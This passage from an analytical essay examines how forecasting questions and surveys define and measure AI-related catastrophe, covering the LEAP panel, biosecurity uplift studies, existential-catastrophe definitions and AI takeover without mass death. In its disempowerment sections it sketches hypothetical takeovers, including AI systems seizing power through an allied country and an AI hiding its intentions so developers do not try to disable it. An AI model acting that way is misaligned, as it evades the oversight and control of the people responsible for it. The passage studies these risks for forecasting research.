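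The excess makes only a small difference to the AI forecast. Scaling the 2025 medians down to add up to 100% would lower AI's attribution share from 28% to 24.5%. Multiplying that share by Tamay's 35% gives an 8.6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, down from 9.8%.

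## Can a question measure AI risk without assigning a cause?

Large disasters seldom have a single cause. Research by Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, suggests that societies usually collapse because political instability, inequality, environmental damage and new technology make each other worse. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) gives the example of the Western Roman Empire, whose apparently sudden fall in 476 followed centuries of political turmoil, economic trouble and military defeat. Historians would still disagree about how to resolve a forecasting question that asked whether invaders would "principally" cause that fall.

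A question writer can avoid the argument by dropping the causal clause and describing two futures, one in which AI advances quickly and one in which it advances slowly. Forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe from any cause in each future, and the difference shows how much danger they think faster progress adds:

added risk = P(catastrophe, given rapid progress) − P(catastrophe, given slow progress)

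Not having to assign a cause helps most with structural risk. A forecaster who believed that AI-driven rivalry would raise the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 20% could report an added risk of 10 percentage points.

### The LEAP survey

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about two such futures in Wave 9 of LEAP, the survey that also produced the 62% forecast of a much smaller AI disaster. LEAP's panel is broader than the group of AI experts in the 2022 tournament. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered that earlier wave included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The wave was also answered by 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

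Wave 9 defined a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, not counting anyone born during that time. Panellists made separate forecasts for a catastrophe from any cause and for one due to AI. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

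These are the experts' medians for a catastrophe due to AI. The forecasts without a scenario come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid minus slow, in points | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |

The Forecasting Research Institute says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though it adds less than one percentage point. Superforecasters were less worried, and their medians without a scenario were 0.1% for 2030, 0.88% for 2050 and 2.4% for 2100, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

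The forecasts without a scenario should be a weighted average of the others. If the slow and rapid futures were the only two, the experts' medians would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress from the 2030 column, 25% from the 2050 column and 37.5% from the 2100 column. LEAP also has a moderate scenario, so these weights are not real probabilities, but they are at least reasonable. In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that the rapid scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. (The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and changed the wording after readers objected, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) recounts.)

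The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 under rapid progress. The institute's summary of the wave has no matching figure for slow progress, but its other results allow two rough estimates.

One uses the attribution share. The institute divided each respondent's AI forecast by the same person's forecast for any cause, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. In the rapid future this agrees with the medians, since 10% divided by 15% is also 67%. If the same shortcut works in the slow future, then

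P(any cause, given slow progress) ≈ 0.02 / 0.30 ≈ 6.7%

and the added risk is 15 − 6.7, or 8.3 points.

The other estimate starts from the experts' median without a scenario, which was 10% for any cause by 2100. With a 37.5% weight on the rapid future, the slow figure has to be 7% to produce that average, so the added risk is 8 points. With a 24% weight, the slow figure has to be 8.4%, and the added risk is 6.6 points.

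So rapid progress probably adds between 6.5 and 8.5 points to the experts' forecast of a catastrophe from any cause, and it adds 8 points to their forecast of a catastrophe due to AI. If these estimates are about right, asking for a cause did not leave out much extra risk. Either the experts think AI's indirect effects are small, or they had already counted those effects as due to AI.

### Is every future catastrophe an AI catastrophe?

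Which of these is true depends partly on what the panellists thought they were forecasting. The institute introduces the event as a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" but reports the results as forecasts of an "AI-related" one. It later compared them with forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI was "the proximate cause" and called the two questions similar. These descriptions cover different disasters. A nuclear war that grew out of an AI arms race would be related to AI but not directly caused by it. A war that began with an AI system's false alarm would also be AI-related, but people could disagree about whether it meets either of the stricter descriptions.

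A respondent who switched from "directly caused" to "AI-related" might give AI a much higher share of the total. The main attraction of the method is that their any-cause forecasts, and the difference between them, would not change.

In their written reasons, the panellists described very different AI catastrophes. According to Insider.gr, they mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation provoked by AI, and an uncontrolled AI that turns on humanity. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. One participant thought losses on this scale would most plausibly involve human decisions, even if AI had a supporting role.

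The argument about entanglement is probably correct as a prediction about where people will use AI, but it doesn't show that AI makes the world more dangerous. A forecaster might give a 7% chance of catastrophe whether AI progress is slow or rapid. If progress is slow, she thinks 2 of those 7 percentage points involve AI. If it is rapid, AI helps to run every army and laboratory, so she counts all 7. The share of risk she attributes to AI rises from 29% to 100%, although she thinks faster progress adds no risk.

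The LEAP experts as a group do not hold this view, since their total forecast about doubles. Still, some of the rise in the share of risk they attribute to AI could come from relabelling. Subtracting the AI forecast from the any-cause forecast leaves 5 points of other risk in the rapid future and between 4.7 and 6.4 points in the slow one. At the highest slow-future estimate, about a point and a half of risk might have moved from "other" to "AI" without making a catastrophe more likely, while at the lowest estimate none did.

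A high attribution share also doesn't mean that slowing AI down would remove the same share of the danger. If the slow-future figure is 6.7%, the added risk is 55% of the total in the rapid future, compared with an attribution share of 67%. The slow future still contains AI, which the experts give a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. To measure all of the risk from AI, forecasters would need to imagine a third, much stranger scenario in which AI stopped improving or people stopped using it.

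### Epidemics of any human origin

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar design on a narrower danger, the use of large language models to make biological weapons. Its study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models had certain abilities or if new safeguards were in place. An epidemic could count whether or not the people who caused it had used a language model.

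In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The added risk is 1.2 percentage points a year. If both rates stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline and 14% with the more capable models.

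A causal clause would be hard to apply to these epidemics. Investigators might never identify the group responsible, let alone recover its conversations with a chatbot. The any-cause question needs only a death toll and evidence that people started the outbreak. (That can be difficult too, as the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows.)

It also gives a clearer answer when AI speeds up a state weapons programme by a year. If the attack comes in 2028 instead of 2029, annual forecasts would show more risk in 2028 and less in 2029, while a forecast for the whole decade would show almost no difference. Neither is wrong, but the annual figure may include attacks that AI only brought forward.

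The condition in this study is more precise than "rapid progress", because anyone can check a test score. However, knowing how to solve a laboratory problem on paper is different from solving it at the bench. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together after they learned what the others had predicted.

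The forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from using language models. This makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. Someone who can grow a virus still has to want to kill people, obtain the materials and avoid getting caught. The earlier study's fivefold rise in risk is larger, but it assumed several new abilities at once, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

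### Disasters that AI prevents

AI might also stop some catastrophes, for example by helping scientists to design a vaccine in time. The difference between two any-cause forecasts combines both effects:

added risk = risk from catastrophes that rapid AI causes − risk from catastrophes that it prevents

Suppose rapid AI progress would cause a catastrophe in 6% of possible futures and prevent one in another 4%. The added risk is 2 percentage points. A government deciding whether to slow AI down might reasonably start from that figure, at least if it cares only about mass death. A regulator trying to make AI systems safer needs the 6% figure, because better safety rules could prevent some of those catastrophes while keeping the benefits. An added risk of zero could mean that AI is harmless, or that it kills a billion people in some futures and saves a billion in others.

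Asking for both AI-caused and any-cause forecasts, as LEAP did, partly solves this problem. If the AI forecast rises by more than the any-cause forecast, forecasters may expect AI to prevent some other disasters. The LEAP estimates are consistent with up to about 1.4 points of prevention by 2100, but relabelling could explain the same points.

### Two futures that differ in other ways

Futures with and without rapid AI progress also differ in other ways, and a conditional forecast treats rapid progress as possible evidence of those differences. If governments speed up AI because they expect a war, a future with rapid progress is more dangerous than one without it, even if AI does nothing to cause the danger.

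Imagine that AI has no effect on the chance of a catastrophe, and that there is a 10% chance of an arms race between great powers. With an arms race, rapid AI progress has a 60% chance and a catastrophe a 20% chance. Without one, the chances are 20% and 5%. Rapid progress then happens in 6% of futures with an arms race and 18% of futures without one, or 24% in total, so

P(catastrophe, given rapid progress) = (0.06 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.05) / 0.24 = 8.75%

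P(catastrophe, given no rapid progress) = (0.04 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.05) / 0.76 ≈ 5.8%

The subtraction gives an added risk of about 3 points, all of which comes from the arms race.

The opposite error can also occur, making slow AI progress look dangerous. A nuclear war in 2028 would probably destroy chip factories and hold back AI research, so it would fall in the future where AI progress is slow.

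Question writers could reduce both errors by telling forecasters to imagine the research going unexpectedly well or badly while everything else stays as it is today. The LEAP panellists seem to have reasoned somewhat like this already. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt, which is a claim about the effects of AI progress. But they may still have pictured a more hostile world when they imagined rapid progress.

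### Small differences between small numbers

Subtraction also magnifies errors. If the any-cause medians of 15% and 6.7% were each off by up to one point, the added risk could be anywhere from 6.3 to 10.3 points. The slow figure also depends on the rounding of "roughly 30%", since it would be 8% with a share of 25% and 5.7% with a share of 35%.

The forecasts for 2030 are even more fragile. The slow-progress median of 0.08% is one chance in 1,250. If it had been one in 500, the ratio between the two futures would have fallen from 12.5 to 5, yet few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between those odds. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Recruiting more panellists would make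 the medians more stable, but it wouldn't make individual experts more certain.

It helps to compare each forecaster's risk estimates for the two futures with each other. Someone whose estimates are both twice as high as everyone else's will report twice the added risk but the same ratio. The institute made this kind of comparison when it calculated attribution shares person by person, and added risk should be calculated the same way.

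The institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard launched in September 2026, makes this kind of comparison using language models as the forecasters. At launch, the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause, and 8.5% for one from any cause. The individual models' AI forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so a difference between two models would mostly reflect the choice of models. To measure the effect of AI progress, AIRO instead has each model forecast the top score six months ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI models are. Each model then repeats its risk forecast, assuming the score will be at the 75th percentile of its own predictions. This assumption raised the forecast of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would add only about 0.2 percentage points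 to the launch figure of 0.47%.

Even a careful comparison can't be fully checked, because only one of the futures will happen. If AI progress is rapid, nobody will learn whether the slow-progress forecast was accurate. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay co-written by an adviser to LEAP, argues that estimates of existential risk from AI don't come from a validated model or method. Much of that objection also applies to estimates of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, and subtracting one unvalidated estimate from another doesn't answer it.

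Forecasts about less severe harms are easier to check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) points out that people can observe smaller losses of money or life, which might tell them something about larger risks. AIRO includes some of these smaller harms, such as harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and its capability forecasts cover only six months. If repeated often enough, such forecasts could show whether harm increases when AI advances faster than expected. They would still provide little evidence about whether the same pattern continues up to 800 million deaths.

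## How do questions treat loss of human control without mass death?

Suppose AI systems come to run every army, bank and government. They keep eight billion people fed and healthy, but never again let them decide anything important. A question about the death of a tenth of humanity would resolve No, and so would one about fewer than 5,000 survivors. Removing the requirement that AI be the cause would not change either result, because the answers would still depend on how many people died. Yet many of the people most worried about AI would call this one of the worst possible outcomes. It is an example of *disempowerment*, in which humans survive but no longer control their collective future.

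### Why extinction is too narrow

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys ways of defining the worst outcomes and finds that extinction alone leaves out too much. Her examples include a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds, and an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to rule the world permanently. A death count would probably register the war, but it would miss the regime if the takeover killed few people.

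Most writers on the subject avoid this problem by defining an existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. Nick Bostrom's definition covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a desirable future, and Toby Ord's is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. These definitions cover the regime, but no database records humanity's potential, and it isn't clear what "potential" means. Greaves considers reading it as the best future still possible. She imagines a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so on this reading the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe.

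She prefers to measure the fall in expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event is an existential catastrophe if

(expected value before − expected value after) / (expected value before − value if humanity painlessly died out now) > α

where α is a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%. As an invented example, put extinction at 0, today's prospects at 100, a future under the dictatorship at 5 and a future after its overthrow at 100. The takeover leaves an expected value of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. That is a loss of 94%, so the takeover counts even if α is 90%.

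This formula would hardly work in a forecasting question, because the resolver would have to make the value judgments. Greaves points out that AI replacing humans as the dominant species would not necessarily be a catastrophe if the AI were intelligent and sentient. Two resolvers could give opposite answers about the same takeover if only one of them agreed with her.

Permanence is just as hard to establish. In another of her cases, a grim dictatorship has AI technology that makes it impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes that the regime will fall. The catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover, yet the resolver might never see the evidence. The resolver could also make the opposite mistake, because a regime that looks permanent in 2100 might collapse in 2130.

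The alternative is to replace words such as "desirable" with facts that anyone can check. Greaves warns that this usually narrows a definition, and that the choice of facts depends on the author's beliefs about which cases matter.

### A million years of collapse

The Forecasting Research Institute had to make that choice in 2023, when it ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put AI-caused extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks in April and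 May, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined the event as any one of these:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.

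The study calls the second and third outcomes "unrecoverable collapse". World GDP was about $100 trillion in 2022, so the economic condition requires a fall of about 99%. No one could verify that a collapse lasted a million years, but the requirement makes clear to forecasters that it must be permanent. Both conditions concern the size of what remains, regardless of who controls it.

Josh Rosenberg, the study's lead author, later explained that the team first tried to use a broader definition, close to Ord's. After interviewing experts, the team could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and the destruction of long-term potential was even harder to define. Advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger, so the team settled for those.

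By the end of the project, the median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fallen from 25% to 20% among the concerned. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap, as the highest among sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned was 2.4%.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk after GPT-4's release, which is a reason to think the world had become safer. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". That person may have been as worried as before, but the change could only appear in the study as a fall in risk.

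Rosenberg and colleagues also checked whether their demanding definition of existential catastrophe had created the disagreement. They asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100. The median rose to 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. The concerned group's median was 167 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe and 32 times for mass death. Some of the original gap therefore came from the sceptics' belief that survivors would recover, but a large gap remained. The check did not cover a takeover without mass death, because both questions were about how many people would survive.

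### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the definition would cover only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse or the population to fall so far. He thought AI systems that took over would probably oversee an enormous economic boom, and that whoever held power would probably keep some humans alive.

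Greenblatt gave several examples that the definition excludes. In one, AI systems seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but spare the rest and leave them a tiny share of a vastly larger economy. In another, they gain control of an AI company, then ally with a powerful country and gradually take it over. A massacre would at first offend the human allies they depend on, and once they no longer need allies, they would gain nothing from it. AI systems might also win legal rights and acquire most of the world's wealth through their own work, without breaking the more basic property laws. Greenblatt conceded that people could disagree about how bad the bloodless cases are, since everyone alive at the time might live comfortably.

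If his estimate is right, the definition greatly affects how worried a forecaster appears. Someone who gave a 40% chance of a catastrophic takeover would put only about 10% on the institute's question. But multiplying the concerned group's 20% by four to estimate their chance of a takeover would be a mistake. Their 32% forecast for the death of most of humanity suggests that they expected AI to be much deadlier than Greenblatt did, as he noticed.

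He suggested testing who is in control by asking whether the AI systems could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Rosenberg found this direction helpful and agreed that the important thing to define was AI control of resources and power. The test would count the bloodless takeovers. However, it depends on what the systems could do, and a resolver may have no evidence of that unless the systems do it.

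The first condition alone would also count AI systems that people had deliberately and wisely put in charge, so Greenblatt wanted a second. Either nobody intended these systems to take over from humans, or the people who appointed them would later think that better-aligned systems, or continued human control, would have been much better. He regretted how complicated the wording had to be. Checkable facts are meant to reduce reliance on the resolver's judgment, but this condition requires the resolver to judge what people would later think of their decision.

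### When would AI be in charge?

The study included a question about AI displacing humans because some participants and early readers wanted to discuss takeover. Each forecaster estimated when, if ever, they would agree that AI had replaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". AI would also have to be at least as powerful relative to humans as humans were relative to other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

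The comparison with other species is vivid but imprecise, because human power over them varies. Humans could wipe out the rhinoceros in a few years but have never managed to get rid of rats. An AI could have the kind of power over people that humans have over rhinoceroses long before it had the kind needed to eliminate rats.

Displacement need not be bad, either. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good. Rosenberg conceded that the definition includes a world in which people choose to defer to AI advisers, and that it is unclear about futures in which humans merge with AI. The concerned group's median forecasts were displacement by 2045 but only a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, so they must have expected many futures in which AI is in charge and the economy and population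 survive. The two answers don't show whether they thought those futures would be wonderful or horrible.

The sceptics gave a late date even though they expected AI to become highly capable. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. They thought AI could be better than people at most mental work and still be far from running the world.

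The two groups agreed more about harm from AI when a question looked ahead a thousand years. It covered AI causing any of these outcomes:

- human extinction, whether intended by AI, unintended or the result of misuse
- a 50% fall in the human population because of misaligned AI
- average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse

The sceptics' median for the whole set was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

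The question changed both the deadline and the list of outcomes, so it is hard to say which change narrowed the gap between the groups' forecasts. The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 is about 0.0015% a year. At that rate, the risk over a thousand years would be only 1.5%, so most of their 30% must come from the added outcomes or from a belief that AI will become more dangerous after 2100. The second explanation is plausible because they expect displacement to happen late.

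Well-being is a reasonable way to make "dystopia" measurable, since researchers already ask people to rate their lives. These ratings would reveal a miserable dictatorship if people could answer honestly, but they would miss a comfortable one. They might even rise if AI systems looked after humans as a kind owner looks after a dog.

### Frozen accounts and cancelled passports

A question can also look for early, local signs that people are losing control. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed an expert who imagined a "warning shot" in which AI took away many people's control over their own destiny in some important area of administration, for example by blacklisting them. The writers turned this into a question on *administrative disempowerment*, which resolves Yes if AI systems meet any one of five tests in a single country by 2030. For most of the tests, they supplied a real figure for comparison.

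| Area | What AI systems must do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Keep at least 1% of the population from all or a non-trivial part of their money for a year or more, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020; several Chinese banks froze over $5 billion for at least nine months in 2022 |
| Voting | Stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election, or throw out their votes | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction |
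| Travel | Restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months, through travel bans or the loss of documents such as passports and driving licences | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Internet | Restrict more than 10% of the population from the internet, or from legal parts or functions of it, for at least three months | None |
| Housing and jobs | Legally restrict more than 5% of citizens from a type or area of housing or employment for at least a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender register |

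Most of the thresholds are far above the comparison figures. Three per cent of Americans is about 10 million people, roughly 120 times the number on the No Fly List. The British accounts are an exception. If each belonged to a different person, the banks' ordinary checks for financial crime affected about 1.2% of the population. If AI systems had made those decisions and the freezes had lasted a year, the question would have resolved Yes, though hardly anyone would say that the British had lost control of their country.

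The internet test could be even easier to meet. Suppose a government bars children under 16 from social media, and platforms use AI to estimate each user's age. In most countries, more than a tenth of the population is under 16. Social media would still be legal, so a literal reader could answer Yes after three months. Yet voters might have demanded the policy, and could reverse it at the next election.

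The question therefore measures automated bureaucracy better than it measures loss of control. None of the tests depends on who made the rules, whether anyone can appeal or whether officials could switch the system off. The expert's original idea was closer to disempowerment because it required significant harm and an inadequate response, such as a poor workaround, but the final wording includes neither condition. An unnecessary freeze could count even if a court ended it after thirteen months with full compensation.

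The question can also miss a real takeover. An AI that secretly controlled a government might let people keep their savings, passports and right to vote, after making sure that their votes had no effect. The power-seeking question from the same study has a similar gap, because it depends on developers trying to disable or destroy the system. If the AI hid its intentions perfectly, or became so powerful that nobody dared to try, the answer would be No.

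These faults matter less if the question is used only as a warning sign, because a country that lets software cut off a twentieth of its voters has probably been careless in other ways too. The superforecasters expected the answer to the administrative question to remove an average of 3.55% of their uncertainty about AI-caused extinction, the second-highest figure in the study's comparison.

Another interview produced a question about AI wrecking institutions such as democracy while people fail to respond. It resolves Yes if, by 2030, an AI system passes several tests of general ability and at least one sign of social decline appears, such as a net shift of 2 million people from democratic to autocratic rule. The question doesn't require the AI to have caused the decline, so it could resolve Yes if a capable system existed in 2029 and a coup unrelated to AI had ended democracy in a country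 of 3 million people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert survey uses a published index of democracy, which makes the outcome much easier to check. The index currently classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries in the group to stay about the same. This forecast is about people losing power to their own governments, which could happen without any AI system taking control. That loss may also be reversible, which makes it much milder than Greaves's permanent regime.

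The survey by Saeri et al., which counted political harm as a catastrophe in its own right, also covered the centralisation of power. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective safeguards. Enough deaths or financial losses would also have qualified as a catastrophe, so the estimate covers more than loss of freedom.

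### Extinction and disempowerment in one answer

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Its best-known question combines extinction and loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, quotes the original version, in which respondents estimate how likely "future AI advances" are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question has no deadline, and respondents must decide for themselves what kind of disempowerment is as severe as extinction.

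The 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers and used three versions of the question. About half of those who answered saw the general version, which referred to "future AI advances". About a quarter saw a version that replaced that phrase with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the rest saw the general wording with a 100-year limit.

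| Version in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Any case in which humans fail to control an advanced AI and it destroys them is also a case in which AI advances destroy them, so the version about control cannot be more probable than the general one. Its median was nevertheless twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but describing a way for the disaster to happen seems to have made it easier to believe. The 100-year limit, which should lower the answer, made little difference.

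IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There’s A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes another result from the survey: the share of researchers giving a chance above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the version. (The article also calls the two 5% medians means, which makes the average researcher seem far less worried than the survey found.)

AI Impacts collected answers for the newest edition of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general version of the question. Across all three versions, 1,489 researchers answered, and their mean was 18.2%. About 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

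The median answer to the general question doubled in a year while the mean rose by only about two points, probably because people answer in round numbers. When nearly half of a group says 10% or more and many of the rest say 5%, a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

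The 10% covers both extinction and disempowerment, so, as Portfolio points out, it is not a forecast of extinction. One researcher might give extinction a 1% chance and disempowerment 9%, while another gives extinction 9% and disempowerment 1%. Both would answer 10%, though only the second thinks an AI catastrophe would probably kill everyone.

It is also unclear whether rule by a human dictator counts. If a small group used AI to rule everyone else permanently, most people would be powerless, but humans would still be in charge. The ambiguity matters because many researchers worry about this kind of outcome. In the same survey, around 70% considered authoritarian control of populations with AI a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

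The table compares four of the definitions on outcomes in which many people survive.

| Outcome | 10% of people die within five years | Existential catastrophe, 2023 study | AI Impacts, general item | Displacement, 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill billions, spare the rest and run a booming economy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take over through an allied country, with few deaths | No | No | Yes, if permanent | Yes |
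| AI systems gain legal rights and acquire most wealth peacefully | No | No | Unsettled | Probably yes |
| People choose to follow AI advisers in everything | No | No | Probably no | Yes |
| A human dictator uses AI to rule the world for good | No | No | Unsettled | Probably no |

The definition of existential catastrophe gives the same answer in every row of the table, including the one in which billions of people die. The displacement question fails to distinguish a violent takeover from a voluntary arrangement.

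Manifold markets often resolve based on whether people survive. If a hostile AI kept people alive in a working economy, the market on why humanity is still alive in 2035 would probably not resolve N/A, and traders would be betting on the reason for humanity's apparent success. The market on whether the population falls below 5,000 would resolve No. Even Manifold's market on a "loss of control" incident would exclude an AI that took over a government without causing damage, because the market has a damage threshold.

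### Separate numbers for takeover and death

Giving each outcome its own probability is clearer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did this in an April 2023 post. His figures for deaths and for lasting damage cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
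| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Any irreversible damage to humanity's future | 46% |

Christiano gave a 46% chance that the future would go permanently wrong. That total combines a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 9% chance that most humans would die without a takeover, and a 15% chance that the future would go wrong in some other way. He expected most people to die in half of takeovers, which adds 11 points to the 9 and makes the overall chance of most humans dying 20%. The other 26 points are for futures that go permanently wrong while most people live, so a question about the death of most of humanity would capture less than half of what worried him.

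Greenblatt's estimate of one quarter is lower partly because he compares against a stricter outcome. A takeover that killed 5 billion people and left 3 billion alive would count toward Christiano's 11%, but it would not meet the 2023 study's definition of existential catastrophe.

The separate figures can easily get lost when other people quote them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) introduces a list of individual estimates with a survey result about extinction risk, and gives Christiano's estimate as 46%. That is well above the 10–20% listed for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, but Christiano's figure for the death of most humans was 20%, the top of Hinton's range. The paper notes that definitions of "doom" vary between extinction, permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe, but the list doesn't show which definition applies to each number.

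In September 2026, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline mentions extinction, but the quotation refers only to loss of control. Unless Christiano has changed his mind about what follows a takeover, he thinks there is about an even chance that most people would survive it.

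## Who decides whether AI was the cause?

After a disaster, someone has to apply the criteria and declare an answer, so a forecast about an AI-caused catastrophe is partly a forecast of that decision. Suppose a disaster involving AI has a 10% chance of happening, and the resolver would rule that AI caused it in 60% of cases. Then

P(Yes) = P(disaster) × P(ruled AI-caused, given the disaster) = 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%

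The price depends on both the chance of the disaster and the chance that the resolver will say Yes if it happens, and readers can't work out either one from the price alone. A price of 6% could come from traders who give the disaster a 10% chance and expect the resolver to say Yes 60% of the time. It could also come from traders who give the disaster a 30% chance but expect a stricter resolver to say Yes only 20% of the time.

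Questions about smaller harms give the best evidence of how resolvers behave, because traders argue with the resolvers in the comments while the market is still open.

### The question's author

On Manifold, a question's author normally decides, using whatever evidence they find convincing. The table lists authors' answers to hard cases that traders raised. *If an AI system is responsible for the deaths of >= 5000* is about which company would be most to blame if AI killed at least 5,000 Americans by the end of 2027. *OpenAI memory-using chatbot causes fatal domestic dispute by EOY2026?* is about deaths in family conflicts.

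| Market | Disputed case | Author's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or 100 lives | A person reviewed, edited and submitted faulty code that a chatbot wrote | Hesitant to blame the AI |
| $1 billion or 100 lives | People skipped checks on the AI that their contract required | Yes |
| $1 billion or 100 lives | Terrorists build a bomb with a chatbot's help | Yes if the chatbot invented a much more powerful type, No if a manual would have been enough |
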